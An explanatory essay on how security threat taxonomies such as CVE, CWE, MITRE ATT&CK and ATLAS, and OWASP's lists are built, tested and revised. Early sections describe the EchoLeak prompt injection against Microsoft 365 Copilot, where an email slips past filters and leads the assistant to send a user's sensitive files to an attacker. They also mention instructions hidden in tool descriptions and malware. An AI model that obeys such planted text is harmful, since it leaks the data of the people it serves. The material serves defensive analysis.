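# How security threat taxonomies are built, tested and kept current as AI changes

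## What a threat taxonomy is and how one can be tested

A security threat taxonomy is a published scheme that names and sorts attacks, software flaws or risks. Some taxonomies are strict classifications in which every case has exactly one place, while others are catalogues or ranked lists. They give security teams a shared vocabulary, so that a bank and its software supplier can describe an attack in the same terms, and they help a team see which defences it lacks. Most of the widely used taxonomies were first developed for ordinary software and networks. Their maintainers have since had to add attacks on AI systems, many of which are written in plain language instead of code.

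### One attack in five kinds of list

In June 2025 the firm Aim Security published EchoLeak, a way to steal data through Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant that can read its user's email and files. According to Dark Reading's *Researchers Detail Zero-Click Copilot Exploit 'EchoLeak'* (2025), the attacker sends the victim an email that reads like instructions to a person, so it gets past Microsoft's filter for commands aimed at Copilot. Copilot then follows the instructions, finds the most sensitive material it can access and attaches it to a web address on the attacker's server. Copilot normally removed unsafe links, but it missed those written in one notation. Another safeguard, a browser rule, limited which sites could supply images, and the researchers got around it through two other Microsoft products, SharePoint and Teams. No one has to click on anything. Reddy and Gujral, in *EchoLeak*,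 classify the attack as a prompt injection, in which a language model treats outside text as a command.

The narrowest list that includes EchoLeak is the register of vulnerabilities, which are single exploitable flaws in single products. EchoLeak is numbered CVE-2025-32711 there, so Microsoft and its customers can be sure they are discussing the same flaw. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), the entry in the Spanish national cybersecurity institute's copy of the register, rates the flaw's severity at 9.3 out of 10.

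A weakness is a type of mistake that can lead to many vulnerabilities. CWE, a list maintained by the US non-profit MITRE, names these types so that programmers can learn to avoid them. INCIBE's copy labels EchoLeak CWE-77, command injection. The change log in *CVE-2025-32711* (2025), a mirror of the register, shows that CWE-74, a broader family of injection flaws, replaced that label on 20 February 2026. The flaw itself had not changed, and Microsoft had fixed it eight months earlier.

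Technique catalogues describe what the attacker does. MITRE publishes ATT&CK for intrusions into ordinary computer systems and ATLAS for attacks on AI, and defenders use both to rehearse attacks and look for gaps in detection. Each groups techniques under tactics, the attacker's goals at each stage. For EchoLeak, a zero-click prompt injection attack on M365 Copilot, an obvious candidate is the ATLAS technique "LLM Prompt Injection", to which MITRE's *Updates* (2025) added a "Triggered" variant. Analysts have nevertheless chosen different techniques. Servtep's online write-up *M365 Copilot Zero-Click Prompt Injection (EchoLeak)* files the attack under ATT&CK's "Exploit Public-Facing Application". The security vendor Aviatrix, in a summary of an attack with the same CVE number, lists eight techniques but not the one Servtep chose. Its list includes "User Execution: Malicious Link", which is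 an odd label because the attack needs no click.

Ranked lists show developers which risks to worry about first. OWASP, a non-profit foundation for software security, publishes a Top 10 of risks for applications that use large language models (LLMs). Prompt injection ranks first in the 2026 edition, according to SC Media, and also ranked first in the previous one, according to the vendor Invicti. But OWASP's (2025) quarterly round-up of exploits listed EchoLeak under "LLM02: Indirect Prompt Injection" and "LLM09: Overreliance on AI Content Approvals", although the second entry on the official list was sensitive information disclosure.

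Finally, incident databases collect events so that others can learn from them. The AI Incident Database includes the Dark Reading article as report 5329, although Dark Reading knew of no customer whom the attack had compromised. This fits the database's rules. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) explains that the database accepts near misses, whereas the OECD, an intergovernmental organisation of mostly wealthy countries, requires that harm has occurred. The OECD's own monitor applies this requirement loosely. In June 2026 it listed SearchLeak, a similar Copilot flaw, in an entry titled *Critical SearchLeak Vulnerability in Microsoft 365 Copilot Exposes Sensitive Data* (OECD, 2026). An AI-generated note in the entry cites Microsoft's patch as confirmation of realised harm, although a patch is evidence only that a flaw existed, not that anyone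 used it. The entry's summary names the security firm that found the flaw but no victim.

Much of this variety is harmless. CVE numbers and OWASP ranks serve different purposes, and Sidhu and colleagues argue that a database can usefully apply several taxonomies at once. Disagreement within a single list is more troubling because the label then depends on who assigned it or when.

### The classical criteria

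Computer scientists took up this problem in the 1990s. *A Taxonomy of Computer Program Security Flaws* (Carl Landwehr and colleagues, 1994) documented 50 real flaws and sorted them three ways, by how the flaw got into the program (by intent or by accident), when it got in, and where in the system it sat. *How to Systematically Classify Computer Security Intrusions* (Ulf Lindqvist and Erland Jonsson, 1997) drew on experiments in which students attacked a university computer system. Lindqvist and Jonsson sorted the intrusions once by technique and once by result, and they wanted every category to have a written test for membership.

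In *A Common Language for Computer Security Incidents* (1998), John Howard and Thomas Longstaff set out criteria that later authors often repeat. Categories should be mutually exclusive, so that no case belongs in more than one, and exhaustive, so that every case fits in one. They should be unambiguous, with definitions clear enough to settle where a case goes. Classification should be repeatable, so that a second person, or the same person a year later, reaches the same answer. A taxonomy should also be useful and accepted by its community.

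Exclusivity is hard to achieve for attacks like EchoLeak, which combines a deceptive email, the evasion of a filter and the removal of data. A scheme that allows only one category per attack would have to ignore two of these. Howard and Longstaff avoided this problem by splitting an attack into parts (tool, vulnerability, action, target and unauthorised result) and classifying each part separately. ATT&CK gives up exclusivity at the level of the attack and allows many techniques to be assigned to one intrusion.

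The criteria also conflict. The easiest way to make a scheme exhaustive and repeatable is to use very broad categories, but that makes it less useful. Howard and Longstaff accepted that any taxonomy only approximates reality and will fall short somewhere. Sidhu and colleagues still list as an open problem whether incident taxonomies can be exclusive and exhaustive without becoming too coarse to be informative.

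### Nickerson's method

The criteria describe a finished taxonomy but not how to build one. Robert Nickerson, Upkar Varshney and Jan Muntermann provided a procedure in *A Method for Taxonomy Development and Its Application in Information Systems* (2013). They define a taxonomy as a set of dimensions, each with two or more characteristics, such that every object has exactly one characteristic in each dimension.

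The author first chooses a meta-characteristic, the overall purpose from which all the dimensions must follow, and sets the conditions for stopping. On an empirical pass, the author then takes a batch of real cases, looks for features that separate them and groups those features into dimensions. On a conceptual pass, the author proposes dimensions from theory and checks whether they fit the cases. After each pass, the author checks the stopping conditions and, if any is unmet, makes another pass of whichever kind looks more promising.

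Three cases in OWASP's round-up, for example, involve hidden instructions: in an email (EchoLeak), in the description of a software tool that a model reads before using it, and in a malware file, where the text is meant to make an AI virus scanner report the file as safe. An empirical pass would yield the dimension "where the text hides", with three characteristics. A conceptual pass might add "whether the user must act". In a fourth case, CAIN, the attacker tampers with the system prompt, the standing instructions that an application gives its model. This requires a new characteristic, so the loop cannot stop yet.

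The method has eight objective stopping conditions. One requires the author to have examined all the objects or a representative sample, and another requires every characteristic to apply to at least one object. Three require the taxonomy to be stable, meaning that in the last round the author did not merge or split any objects, add any dimensions or characteristics, or merge or split existing ones. The remaining three rule out duplicate dimensions, duplicate characteristics within a dimension and duplicate combinations of characteristics. The method also has five subjective conditions, which require the taxonomy to be concise, robust, comprehensive, extendible and explanatory.

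### What an author's own check can establish

*Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) applies all thirteen conditions to its own taxonomy, which sorts the people who might misuse open-weight AI models. Anyone can download the trained parameters of these models, and nobody can withdraw them afterwards. Zhang proposes that developers state which attacker a safety test assumes before running it. The taxonomy describes attackers by technical sophistication, domain knowledge, organisation, infrastructure, money and time. Infrastructure has four tiers and the other attributes have five each, which makes 29 tiers and 12,500 possible profiles.

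Zhang reports that the taxonomy meets every condition. Readers can verify some of these answers from the scheme itself. The six attributes are plainly different from one another, and a grid cannot contain the same combination twice. The stability conditions rest on Zhang's report that a final review led to no changes. That result depends on one author's judgment, and another author might have made further changes.

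Zhang's answers are weakest on the conditions that require checking against real cases. For the condition requiring a representative sample, Zhang cites a review of the literature on terrorism, weapons and cyberattacks. Some tiers do draw on data, such as the money tiers, whose sources include a study of forty terrorist plots in Western Europe. But Zhang did not classify a set of actual attackers on all six attributes. For the condition that every characteristic has an object, Zhang answers that each tier has at least one "plausible" type of actor. This is a weaker test than requiring a real actor, since an author can generally imagine somebody to fill a tier.

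Zhang's two worked examples suggest what a second reader might have caught. The first is a radicalised graduate student with little experience of AI beyond basic consumer interfaces. Zhang assigns the student to the second tier of technical sophistication, which is defined as running one's own models, but the first tier, prompting through existing interfaces, looks like the better fit. The second example is a criminal gang with "intermediate" fluency, which Zhang assigns to the third tier although the second tier is named "Intermediate". Zhang also places the gang in a tier for infrastructure that the attacker owns and controls, although the gang rents its infrastructure. Someone applying the definitions literally would change these three of the twelve assignments. The profiles are only a few sentences long and Zhang may have had fuller characters in mind, but a self-check cannot reveal such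 differences.

### Reliability

The direct test is to give several people the same cases and compare their labels. Reliability is the degree to which they match. The simplest measure, the percentage of cases on which two analysts agree, flatters a taxonomy with few categories, because the analysts will often agree by luck. Cohen's kappa, which the psychologist Jacob Cohen introduced in 1960, corrects for this:

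kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose two analysts sort 100 incidents into "flaw in the model" and "flaw in the surrounding software", and each uses each label half the time. If they labelled at random, they would both pick the first label in 0.5 × 0.5 = 25% of cases and both pick the second in another 25%, so they would agree 50% of the time by chance. If they agree on 80 incidents, kappa is (0.8 − 0.5) / (1 − 0.5) = 0.6, meaning their agreement is 60% of the way from chance to perfect. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement, and 0 is no better than chance.

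Agreement is harder to measure when a catalogue allows many labels per case. One approach treats every technique as a separate yes-or-no question, but this makes the raw percentage of agreement nearly meaningless. In the two readings of EchoLeak above, Servtep assigned one technique and Aviatrix assigned eight different ones. If both had chosen from a pool of 200, they would agree on the 191 techniques that neither picked, giving 95.5% agreement even though they had no labels in common. Kappa for the same data is about −0.01.

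High reliability does not show that a taxonomy's labels are correct or useful. Two analysts with the same training can make the same mistake every time. A scheme that sorted attacks by the weekday they were disclosed would have a reliability score close to 1, even though its categories would tell analysts nothing about how the attacks work.

### Coverage

Coverage is the share of a stated set of threats or incidents for which a taxonomy has a fitting entry. An "other" category doesn't count as a fitting entry, because anything can go in it. Suppose an analyst sorts 200 incidents using ten named categories and an "other". If "other" counts, coverage is 100%, as it would be for any set of incidents. If 80 of the incidents went into "other", the named categories covered 60%, a figure that does depend on how well those categories fit the incidents. In an example from Sidhu and colleagues, most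 incidents would now go into "other" under a taxonomy of AI technologies that predates the transformer, the design behind current language models.

A category can be a catch-all without being called one. In OWASP's 2025 round-up, 11 of the 14 exploits are listed under LLM09, a heading whose wording varies but which refers to "overreliance" on AI content. These include a flaw in how an NVIDIA program unpacks data, attackers trying out stolen passwords, and a Chinese company's transfer of South Korean users' data abroad. It is hard to see what these three have in common. Zhang's top tiers are similar because they have no upper limit on an attacker's wealth.

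The choice of test set can also determine the result in advance. If maintainers write a catalogue from a set of attack reports, it will cover almost all of those reports, so a meaningful measure of coverage needs cases they did not use. Even then, the measure only applies to threats that somebody has recorded. The overlap between independent lists can be used to estimate statistically how many threats remain unrecorded.

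### Predictive validity and reporting bias

People who use a taxonomy to plan defences care most about attacks that have not happened yet. Predictive validity is how well a taxonomy or ranking fixed at one date matches later incidents, and a time-split test measures it. The tester freezes the list and its definitions as they stood on, say, 31 December 2025, and gathers the incidents of 2026 from a source chosen beforehand. Analysts who do not know the ranking then label the incidents. The tester counts how many incidents fit a named entry and compares the ranking with the order of the entries by number of incidents.

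The score needs a baseline for comparison, such as the previous year's most common incident types. If the top three risks on an expert list account for 60% of the following year's incidents, but the three most common types from the previous year account for 65%, the expert list did worse than the baseline.

A tester has to freeze the list because maintainers keep revising it. The ATLAS technique "AI Agent Tool Invocation" used to be called "LLM Plugin Compromise", and MITRE (2026) credits a single project with helping to develop more than 45 new techniques and sub-techniques. Scoring last year's incidents against this year's wording would give the list credit for hindsight. Another problem remains whatever the procedure. If developers fix a risk because the list ranks it first, incidents of that kind become rarer and the ranking looks less accurate.

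The larger problem is reporting bias, the gap between what happens and what is recorded, which arises because some incidents are noticed or disclosed more often than others. A theft by EchoLeak's method would leave every file in place, so the victim would have no reason to suspect it. Banks do notice missing money, such as the about $25 million lost when fraudsters used cloned voices to get past voice checks at banks in Hong Kong, a case in the same OWASP round-up.

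Suppose that in one year there are 200 data thefts by prompt injection and 50 voice-clone frauds, and that 2% of the thefts and 40% of the frauds reach a public database. The database then shows 4 thefts and 20 frauds, so thefts appear to be one-fifth as common as frauds when they were actually four times as common. Dividing each count by its percentage would recover the true numbers, but in practice nobody knows the percentages.

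The real databases have filters of this kind. Sidhu and colleagues describe how the OECD's monitor searches the news media while the AI Incident Database also takes submissions from the public, so an incident that no journalist or volunteer hears about stays out of both. OWASP draws its round-ups from online sources and direct reports, and describes the cases in its 2026 editions as a selection. Companies also miss incidents. A study of generative AI cloud services cited by Sidhu and colleagues found that people, rather than automated monitors, had reported 38.3% of the incidents.

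This makes it difficult to interpret a mismatch between a ranking and the records, such as the one in the Infosecurity Magazine headline *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents*. The experts may overrate prompt injection, or most cases may never come to light, and a count of recorded incidents fits either explanation. The share of incidents that gets recorded can also change over time. If companies in the example installed better logging and the recorded share of thefts rose from 2% to 6%, the database would show 12 thefts the next year instead of 4, even if the actual number of thefts stayed the same. Any list that had moved prompt injection up would then score better on a time-split test.

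## How MITRE turns reported attacks into a catalogue of techniques

ATT&CK began as a tool for MITRE's own researchers. In 2010 MITRE set up the Fort Meade Experiment (FMX) to test ways of detecting intruders on a working part of its corporate network. *MITRE ATT&CK*, the catalogue's design paper (Strom, Applebaum and colleagues, 2018), describes exercises in which one team imitated real attackers and another searched the network's records for signs of the intrusion. The researchers assumed the intruder was already inside and measured how well they detected "documented adversary behavior". Both teams needed a list of that behaviour, the first to plan its attacks and the second to score its detection.

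MITRE drew up the first version of the catalogue in September 2013, for Windows networks only, and published it in May 2015 with 96 techniques under 9 tactics. It later added Mac and Linux, and Strom and colleagues counted 219 techniques as of April 2018. MITRE also created separate catalogues for mobile phones in 2017 and industrial control systems in 2020.

The early tactics covered intruders who steal information but not those who destroy it. MITRE filled that gap in 2019 with a tactic called Impact, citing the rise of ransomware and disk-wiping attacks. In October 2020 it added tactics for activity such as reconnaissance, according to TechTarget's *Mitre ATT&CK*.

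The latest release, v20, came out on 13 October 2026. MITRE gives these totals for its three parts:

| Part | Tactics | Techniques | Sub-techniques | Attacker groups | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enterprise (office networks and cloud services) | 15 | 227 | 479 | 178 | 842 |
| Mobile | 12 | 78 | 47 | 20 | 128 |
| Industrial control systems | 12 | 78 | 26 | 14 | 25 |

A sub-technique is a more specific version of a technique. Under the tactic Credential Access, for example, one technique is to copy passwords and similar secrets out of the operating system, and one of its sub-techniques is to read them from the memory of a particular Windows process. The sub-technique's entry gives examples of named groups or malware doing this, each with a reference, and suggests ways to prevent and detect the behaviour. The software in the table includes both malware and legitimate tools that attackers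 misuse.

### What counts as evidence

MITRE relies mainly on public reporting of real intrusions, according to its *Frequently Asked Questions*. Much of this comes from security vendors' blogs, but the team also uses conference talks, social media posts and malware samples. To judge a source, the team asks whether the account is consistent, whether the author has been reliable before, whether other analysts respect and corroborate the work, and whether the reasoning is sound. It also counts spelling mistakes against a report. It does not accept leaked or classified documents as a basis for threat intelligence.

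Analysts are also supposed to avoid adding details that a report doesn't include. If a report describes malware that communicates over HTTP, the standard web protocol, an analyst should not assume that it used the usual port for web traffic, because attackers sometimes choose another.

In the March 2020 revision of the design paper, Strom and colleagues sort evidence into four grades:

- **Reported:** a public source describes attackers using the behaviour.
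- **Reported, non-public:** only a private source confirms the use, but public sources show that the technique exists.
- **Underreported:** attackers are probably using the behaviour, but people who know about it cannot say so openly. MITRE decides case by case, depending on how credible the source is.
- **Unreported:** no source, public or private, shows attackers using it. This grade includes new methods published by red teams, the security staff or contractors who attack an organisation to test it. MITRE could admit these if they looked useful and attackers seemed likely to adopt them.

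MITRE now appears to have closed the last grade. Its *Contribute* page rules out hypothetical techniques, "lab-only proofs of concept" and behaviour seen only in red-team exercises. In an undated older copy of the page, MITRE asked for behaviour that real attackers use but did not exclude these categories.

According to its outdated FAQ, MITRE uses published research on new techniques that resemble what attackers commonly do, because they "often get used in the wild quickly". The contribution page is probably a better guide to current practice, since it is more specific and twice states the ban on techniques known only from research. Under that rule, EchoLeak alone could not have justified a new ATT&CK technique, because researchers found it and nobody has named a victim.

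### New technique, sub-technique or edit

Once the team accepts that a behaviour is real, it can create a technique or sub-technique, or add the behaviour to an existing entry. To decide, it compares the behaviour with the most similar existing entries on six points: what the attacker achieves, how the attacker does it, who uses it, what it requires, how defenders would detect it and how they would prevent it. If neither the method nor the defence is really different, the behaviour usually goes into an existing entry. Strom and colleagues call the process "as much of an art as it is a science" and work through two cases.

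In process injection, an attacker forces a harmless program that is already running to load and execute malicious code. Its variants share this step, while related methods put a file on the disk or start a new program, which gives defenders different chances to notice the attack. MITRE therefore lists process injection as its own technique, with the variants as sub-techniques.

SQL injection, by contrast, has no entry of its own. In this attack, the attacker enters database commands through a badly secured web page. The flaw is extremely common, and attackers are known to use it to break into web servers. But every version exploits the same kind of programming mistake, and defenders detect and prevent them all in much the same way. The team therefore treats SQL injection as a detail of "Exploit Public-Facing Application", the broad technique under which Servtep filed EchoLeak. Because even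 a very common behaviour can lack its own entry, the number of entries in an area is a poor guide to how much attackers do there.

These judgments have not always been consistent. In 2019 an article from the security vendor Tripwire noted that one technique, Masquerading, covered a very wide range of tricks, while targeted phishing had three separate entries, for attachments, links and other services. PowerShell, a scripting language, had its own entry alongside a general one for scripting. The article attributed this to "ad hoc principles" for deciding what to add.

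MITRE introduced sub-techniques in 2020 largely to fix this. To keep the catalogue maintainable, it allowed each sub-technique only one parent, although Strom and colleagues concede that several parents might have made sense in some cases.

The team can also retire an entry, which MITRE calls "revoked" if another entry replaces it and "deprecated" if none does. MITRE sometimes restores retired entries. Release v20 restored a mobile technique last seen in v11, from 2022, and v18 restored another that MITRE had deprecated in v7, according to Cybersecurity Help's *MITRE releases ATT&CK V18 with major updates*.

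### One entry from report to release

One of the techniques MITRE added in April 2026 hides malicious code in invisible text. Unicode, the standard that gives every written character a number, includes characters that take up space in a file but do not appear on screen. An attacker can encode malicious code in these characters, so that a person checking the file sees only blank space. A short script then decodes it when the program runs. *Techniques : Enterprise ATT&CK Changelog*, from the Center for Threat-Informed Defense, a research centre linked to MITRE, reproduces the entry with its dated references, and much of the entry's history can be reconstructed from them.

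On 10 April 2025, the researcher Rodel Mendrez published a report on a new evasion method in Tycoon2FA, a phishing kit. MITRE released v17 of its catalogue twelve days later, probably too soon to include the method. A report in May described malware delivered through Google Calendar invitations, and another on 18 October described GlassWorm, a self-spreading program that hid its code in a marketplace for programmers' add-ons. MITRE released v18 on 28 October without the entry, although six of the seven sources the entry now cites were already public. The editors retrieved all seven sources on 21 April 2026, and v19 came out a week later.

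The entry therefore came 383 days after the Tycoon2FA report. The release calendar accounts for about half of that, since v18 was the first release with a realistic chance of including the technique. The other six months could reflect a backlog, a wait for more evidence or low priority, and the references don't show which. The entry lag may be longer than 383 days, because someone may have described the trick before any of the cited authors did. One cited article, on hiding instructions to AI systems in invisible text, dates from January 2025.

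The changelog is a poor source for measuring entry lag in bulk because it lists some reissued techniques as "added". One of these, disabling the Windows event log, was already in the catalogue under an older number, and the editors had retrieved several of its references in 2021. Anyone calculating the average lag of the additions in v19 would have to remove reissued entries first.

Anyone can propose a technique. MITRE asks for a description, evidence that real attackers used the behaviour, the closest existing entries and an explanation of how the proposed technique differs from them. It does not promise to reply to proposals or accept them, and it uses many to improve existing entries. MITRE credits contributors publicly. The notes for v19 list about 60, including security vendors, banks, government agencies and people who give only a name or an online handle. The list for v20 has 12.

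MITRE's *Version History* shows major releases every April and October since 2021. The schedule was less regular before that, with three releases in 2019. Smaller releases in between mostly fix typos and data errors.

### What the sourcing rule leaves out

ATT&CK relies on reported attacks, so it is subject to reporting bias. Strom and colleagues acknowledge that the "vast majority" of discovered incidents never become public. Undetected attacks are missing too, and the better a technique evades detection, the less evidence analysts have to report. This is a problem for a catalogue meant to improve detection, because defenders who build their detection around it will find more of the techniques it already lists.

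Private accounts can fill some of the gaps left when victims don't report attacks publicly. A company can often describe how an attacker got in without revealing what the attacker took, and the 2020 rules allow the team to use such accounts. But according to the current contribution page, the team favours proposals with "clear, public references", so a victim who will only speak privately may now find it harder to get a new technique accepted.

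A vendor mostly learns about attacks on its own customers, so a region or sector with few paying customers will produce few reports, however often attackers strike there. The design paper gives no figures by region or sector, but it describes the same problem for types of system. Analysts report fewer intrusions by persistent groups on Linux and Mac computers than on Windows, so the ATT&CK team accepts evidence about other attackers if their methods look similar. A member of the team told Tripwire's podcast that there was little public reporting on cloud services and that the team relied on "talking to folks who have visibility". Contributors outside the United States may broaden the coverage a little. Those credited in v19 include staff of South Korea's internet security agency and of DBS Bank in Singapore.

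Even when a network is closely monitored, authors choose what to report. MITRE's *ATT&CK Sightings* acknowledges a bias towards techniques that are new, interesting or easy to recall. To counter this, MITRE asked organisations for raw records of techniques in use, which can be compared with the published reports.

MITRE has accepted these gaps for practical reasons. Strom and colleagues argue that tying techniques to real incidents keeps out theoretical attacks that are too difficult or not useful enough for anyone to bother with. Public references let users check the evidence. ATT&CK was also never meant to list every possible attack, and the paper refers readers to CWE and to CAPEC, MITRE's list of attack patterns, for something closer to that.

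Strom and colleagues encourage others to use the method for systems with almost no evidence of attacks, such as those that control heating and doors in buildings, but would not call the result an ATT&CK model.

The first reason is persuasive for a security team that can't defend against everything and has a long record of attacks to learn from. It is weaker for new technology, where a lack of reports may only mean that few people have looked. And if attackers adopt published methods as quickly as the FAQ suggests, requiring evidence of use means someone will be attacked before the entry appears. A security team that treats ATT&CK as a complete checklist will miss those attacks, and the design paper warns against using it that way.

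### Splitting Defense Evasion

The largest recent revision concerned behaviour already in the catalogue. Until April 2026, the Enterprise tactic Defense Evasion covered both hiding from security tools and disabling them. D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK v19 Drops April 28* (2026), a guide from a security software vendor, calls it the framework's "most bloated" tactic and explains why combining the two was unhelpful.

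When an attacker gives malware the name of a normal Windows program, the victim's security tools still record what happens, and the analyst has to pick out the malicious event from thousands of ordinary ones. If the attacker instead switches off the antivirus program, its records stop, so the analyst has to notice that they are missing and then check whether the program is still intact. A team could be good at detecting the first attack and unable to detect the second, and a report on its coverage of Defense Evasion would not have shown the difference.

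MITRE had split a tactic for similar reasons before. Collection, in which an attacker gathers data, was originally part of Exfiltration, in which the attacker sends the data out. Strom and colleagues explain that the two steps have different motives, can happen at different times and give defenders separate chances to detect them.

Users had about six months' notice of the new split. MITRE previewed it at its ATT&CKcon 6.0 conference, as D3 Security's *MITRE ATT&CK is Deprecating a Tactic* reported. The second new tactic was then called "Impair Defenses", and Hive Security (2026), a small security blog, was still using that name two days before the release. The final names were Stealth and Defense Impairment. The main changes to the identifiers were these:

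| Before v19 | From v19 |
|---|---|
| TA0005, Defense Evasion | TA0005, Stealth, and TA0112, Defense Impairment |
| T1562, Impair Defenses, with T1562.001, Disable or Modify Tools, and T1562.006, Indicator Blocking | T1685, Disable or Modify Tools |
| T1562.004, the sub-technique for firewalls | T1686, Disable or Modify System Firewall |
| T1211, Exploitation for Defense Evasion | T1211, Exploitation for Stealth, and T1687, Exploitation for Defense Impairment |

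T1562 had been the general technique for damaging defences. It became redundant when damaging defences became a tactic, so MITRE merged it with two of its sub-techniques and gave the other sub-techniques new numbers. Most other techniques kept their numbers and moved to one of the new tactics, although a few went to Execution, Lateral Movement or Privilege Escalation. Some belong to both new tactics, because the same action can be used to hide an attack or to sabotage defences.

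### How a kept identifier corrupts old labels

Security teams attach ATT&CK numbers to their detection rules, and those numbers appear on every alert the rules produce. Software can recognise a retired number such as T1562 and warn the user that it is out of date. TA0005 is still valid, so a search for it still returns results after the update, but those results no longer mean the same thing.

Elastic's *Remap detection rules to MITRE ATT&CK v19*, a guide for users of the company's security monitoring software, explains that each alert stores a copy of the rule's labels from when the alert was created, so correcting a rule changes the labels only on later alerts. A search for TA0005 can therefore return old alerts labelled Defense Evasion together with new ones labelled Stealth.

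Suppose a company gets 100 Defense Evasion alerts a month, 60 about hiding and 40 about disabling defences. After it remaps its rules, two kinds of chart can be misleading without producing an error message. A chart that counts TA0005 alerts would drop from 100 to 60 even if the attackers had changed nothing, and a manager might think an attack campaign had ended. A chart that looks up the current name for each stored number would label all 100 of the earlier alerts "Stealth", including the 40 in which somebody tried to switch off a security tool.

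Elastic suggests searching for TA0005 and TA0112 together, which would restore the total to about 100 in the example but wouldn't separate the older alerts into hiding and sabotage. To separate them, an analyst would have to use the technique numbers and MITRE's crosswalk, a table that matches the old entries to the new ones. This method wouldn't work for records that contain only the tactic, and techniques that now belong to both tactics would remain ambiguous. Research datasets labelled before April 2026 have the same problem if their labels include the number without the version.

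T1211 has a similar problem at the level of techniques. It kept its number but no longer covers cases in which an attacker exploits a flaw to break a defence. Elastic flags rules whose techniques MITRE revoked, but MITRE only renamed T1211. A rule tagged T1211 would get a warning about its old tactic, but its owner would still have to work out which of the two techniques was meant.

Elastic updates the rules it supplies, but customers have to remap the ones they wrote themselves. They open each flagged rule, replace T1562 and other revoked numbers, and decide whether any remaining Defense Evasion rule is about hiding or disabling. Then they look for saved searches, charts and reports that use the old meaning. The rule editor no longer offers v18 or earlier, so customers can't put off the change when writing new rules. Custom rules with a deprecated label also disappear from the customer's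 coverage chart, which can make a company look less protected than it is.

Elastic gives no estimate of the hours involved. D3 Security expects well-organised teams to finish in one "sprint", usually a few weeks of work, and others to take longer. D3 sells software that it says avoids much of this remapping, so it has a reason to stress the difficulty. Still, when MITRE changes a definition, every organisation that writes its own rules has to do this work, and MITRE does none of it.

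### The Advisory Council

Those organisations now have a formal way to advise MITRE. On 25 February 2026, two months before v19, MITRE (2026) announced the members of an ATT&CK Advisory Council. It gave the catalogue's wide use as one reason for the council, citing a 2022 survey in which more than 80% of North American organisations called ATT&CK "critical" or "very important" to their security strategy.

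The council advises on long-term strategy, the programme's sustainability, planned content, methods and quality standards, and openness towards users. It has no governing authority, and MITRE promises only to consider its recommendations.

MITRE describes the council as independent, although two of its twelve members are MITRE employees, including the head of ATT&CK. Six others work for companies that sell security products or intelligence: Microsoft, Google, Recorded Future, CrowdStrike, Huntress and Tidal Cyber. Two more work for JPMorgan Chase and the hospital company HCA Healthcare, which mainly use the catalogue to defend themselves. The last two come from the US government's cybersecurity agency and Purdue University.

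This membership gives MITRE good access to people who investigate attacks, but it is less likely to correct the gaps in regional coverage, because all of the organisations are based in the United States, although one member is Microsoft's deputy security chief for Europe. The council could be more useful on revisions like v19. For example, it could recommend that MITRE issue a new number whenever a tactic's meaning changes, but MITRE would be free to refuse.

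## Whether attack data and independent analysts bear out MITRE's techniques

MITRE's sourcing rule means somebody has used each technique in a real attack. It does not establish how often attackers use the technique, or whether two analysts would recognise it in the same report. To find out how common techniques are, MITRE's Center for Threat-Informed Defense has counted detections from security products in its Sightings Ecosystem project. Other researchers have given the same threat reports to several people, and more recently to language models, and compared which techniques each one identified.

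### How a detection becomes a sighting

In an early pilot, MITRE asked companies for three kinds of record. Mimikatz, a tool that steals passwords from a computer's memory, could lead to any of the three. If a security product records a program reading the part of memory where Windows keeps passwords, that is a direct sighting of a technique. If the product blocks the Mimikatz file before it runs, the company can only report a sighting of the software, because nobody knows what the attacker would have done with it. If another organisation passes on the file's digital fingerprint, that is an indirect sighting. When a product detects several techniques in one attack, the company is supposed to report one sighting with several labels.

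A record of a direct sighting must include a start time, an end time and at least one technique. The company must also state whether a person has confirmed that the detection was not a false alarm. A confirmed record can still have the wrong technique. In MITRE's own example, someone has scheduled a task on a Windows computer, but the record gives the technique as T1088, which was the number for bypassing a Windows permission prompt. The number for scheduled tasks is T1053.

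### Fifteen techniques, most of the sightings

The Center for Threat-Informed Defense has published two studies. The earlier one covered April 2019 to July 2021 and about 1.1 million sightings. The later one covered August 2021 to September 2023 and about 1.6 million, according to the Center's *Key Results*. The Center's *Introduction* lists the later study's partners as the security companies AttackIQ and Fortinet, the Cyber Threat Alliance, HCA Healthcare, JPMorgan Chase and Verizon Business.

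The 15 most common techniques in each study made up 90% of the earlier sightings and 82% of the later ones. The Center thinks the share fell because the later dataset was larger and more varied. The most common technique in the later study was Command and Scripting Interpreter, which covers running commands through tools such as PowerShell, followed by hiding the contents of files and copying tools into the victim's network.

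It is less clear how many of the catalogue's techniques never appeared. *Key Results* counts 173 of 201 techniques as seen, which leaves 28, but the Center's *Additional Analysis* counts 61 as missing and doesn't explain the difference. Reconnaissance had the highest proportion of missing techniques, which is unsurprising because an attacker who researches a company from outside may never touch a computer that the company's security products monitor.

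### Why the ranking depends on the products

These counts include only techniques that a contributor can detect. Nearly 80% of the later study's records came straight from software, with no human check, so a change to one detection rule could produce thousands of new sightings. Something like this may have happened in early 2023, when Modify Registry, in which an attacker changes Windows settings, went from few reports to being the year's most reported technique. The Center could not tell whether attackers had changed their behaviour or a contributor had changed its software.

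The mix of contributors also affects the results. About 90% of the data came from Windows. Brazil and Argentina had the most sightings after the United States, because one contributor mainly served South America. The Center received few sightings from China, Japan or Russia, most likely because its contributors had little visibility there.

Rankings of techniques vary with how the sources observe attacks. The research firm Cyentia compared 22 industry sources in *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques* and called Valid Accounts, the use of genuine log-in details, a "dominant force". That technique is not in the Center's later top 15. One plausible reason is that a log-in with the right password looks normal to a security product, while someone investigating a break-in afterwards can work out that the password was stolen. Cyentia found that firms offering managed security or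 incident response reported two to three times as many different techniques as sources that relied only on product data or public material.

Security Boulevard's *80% of Att&Ck Mitre Techniques Now Dedicated to Evasion and Persistence* (2026) reports that Process Injection ranked first in Picus Labs' analysis of 1.1 million malicious files from 2025. It ranked eighth in the Center's later study, which covered different years and used different material. Either difference could explain the gap.

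An AI company can also observe attackers through their use of its models. Anthropic studied accounts that had misused its Claude models in a period ending in March 2026, and its *attack navigator* lists 482 different techniques among 13,873 actions. That figure must include sub-techniques, because ATT&CK has fewer than 250 techniques without them. The Center found only 353 techniques and sub-techniques in more than a hundred times as many sightings. Anthropic used a newer version of ATT&CK with more entries, but it could also see requests that attackers made before reaching anyone's network.

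### Whether the earlier ranking forecast the later one

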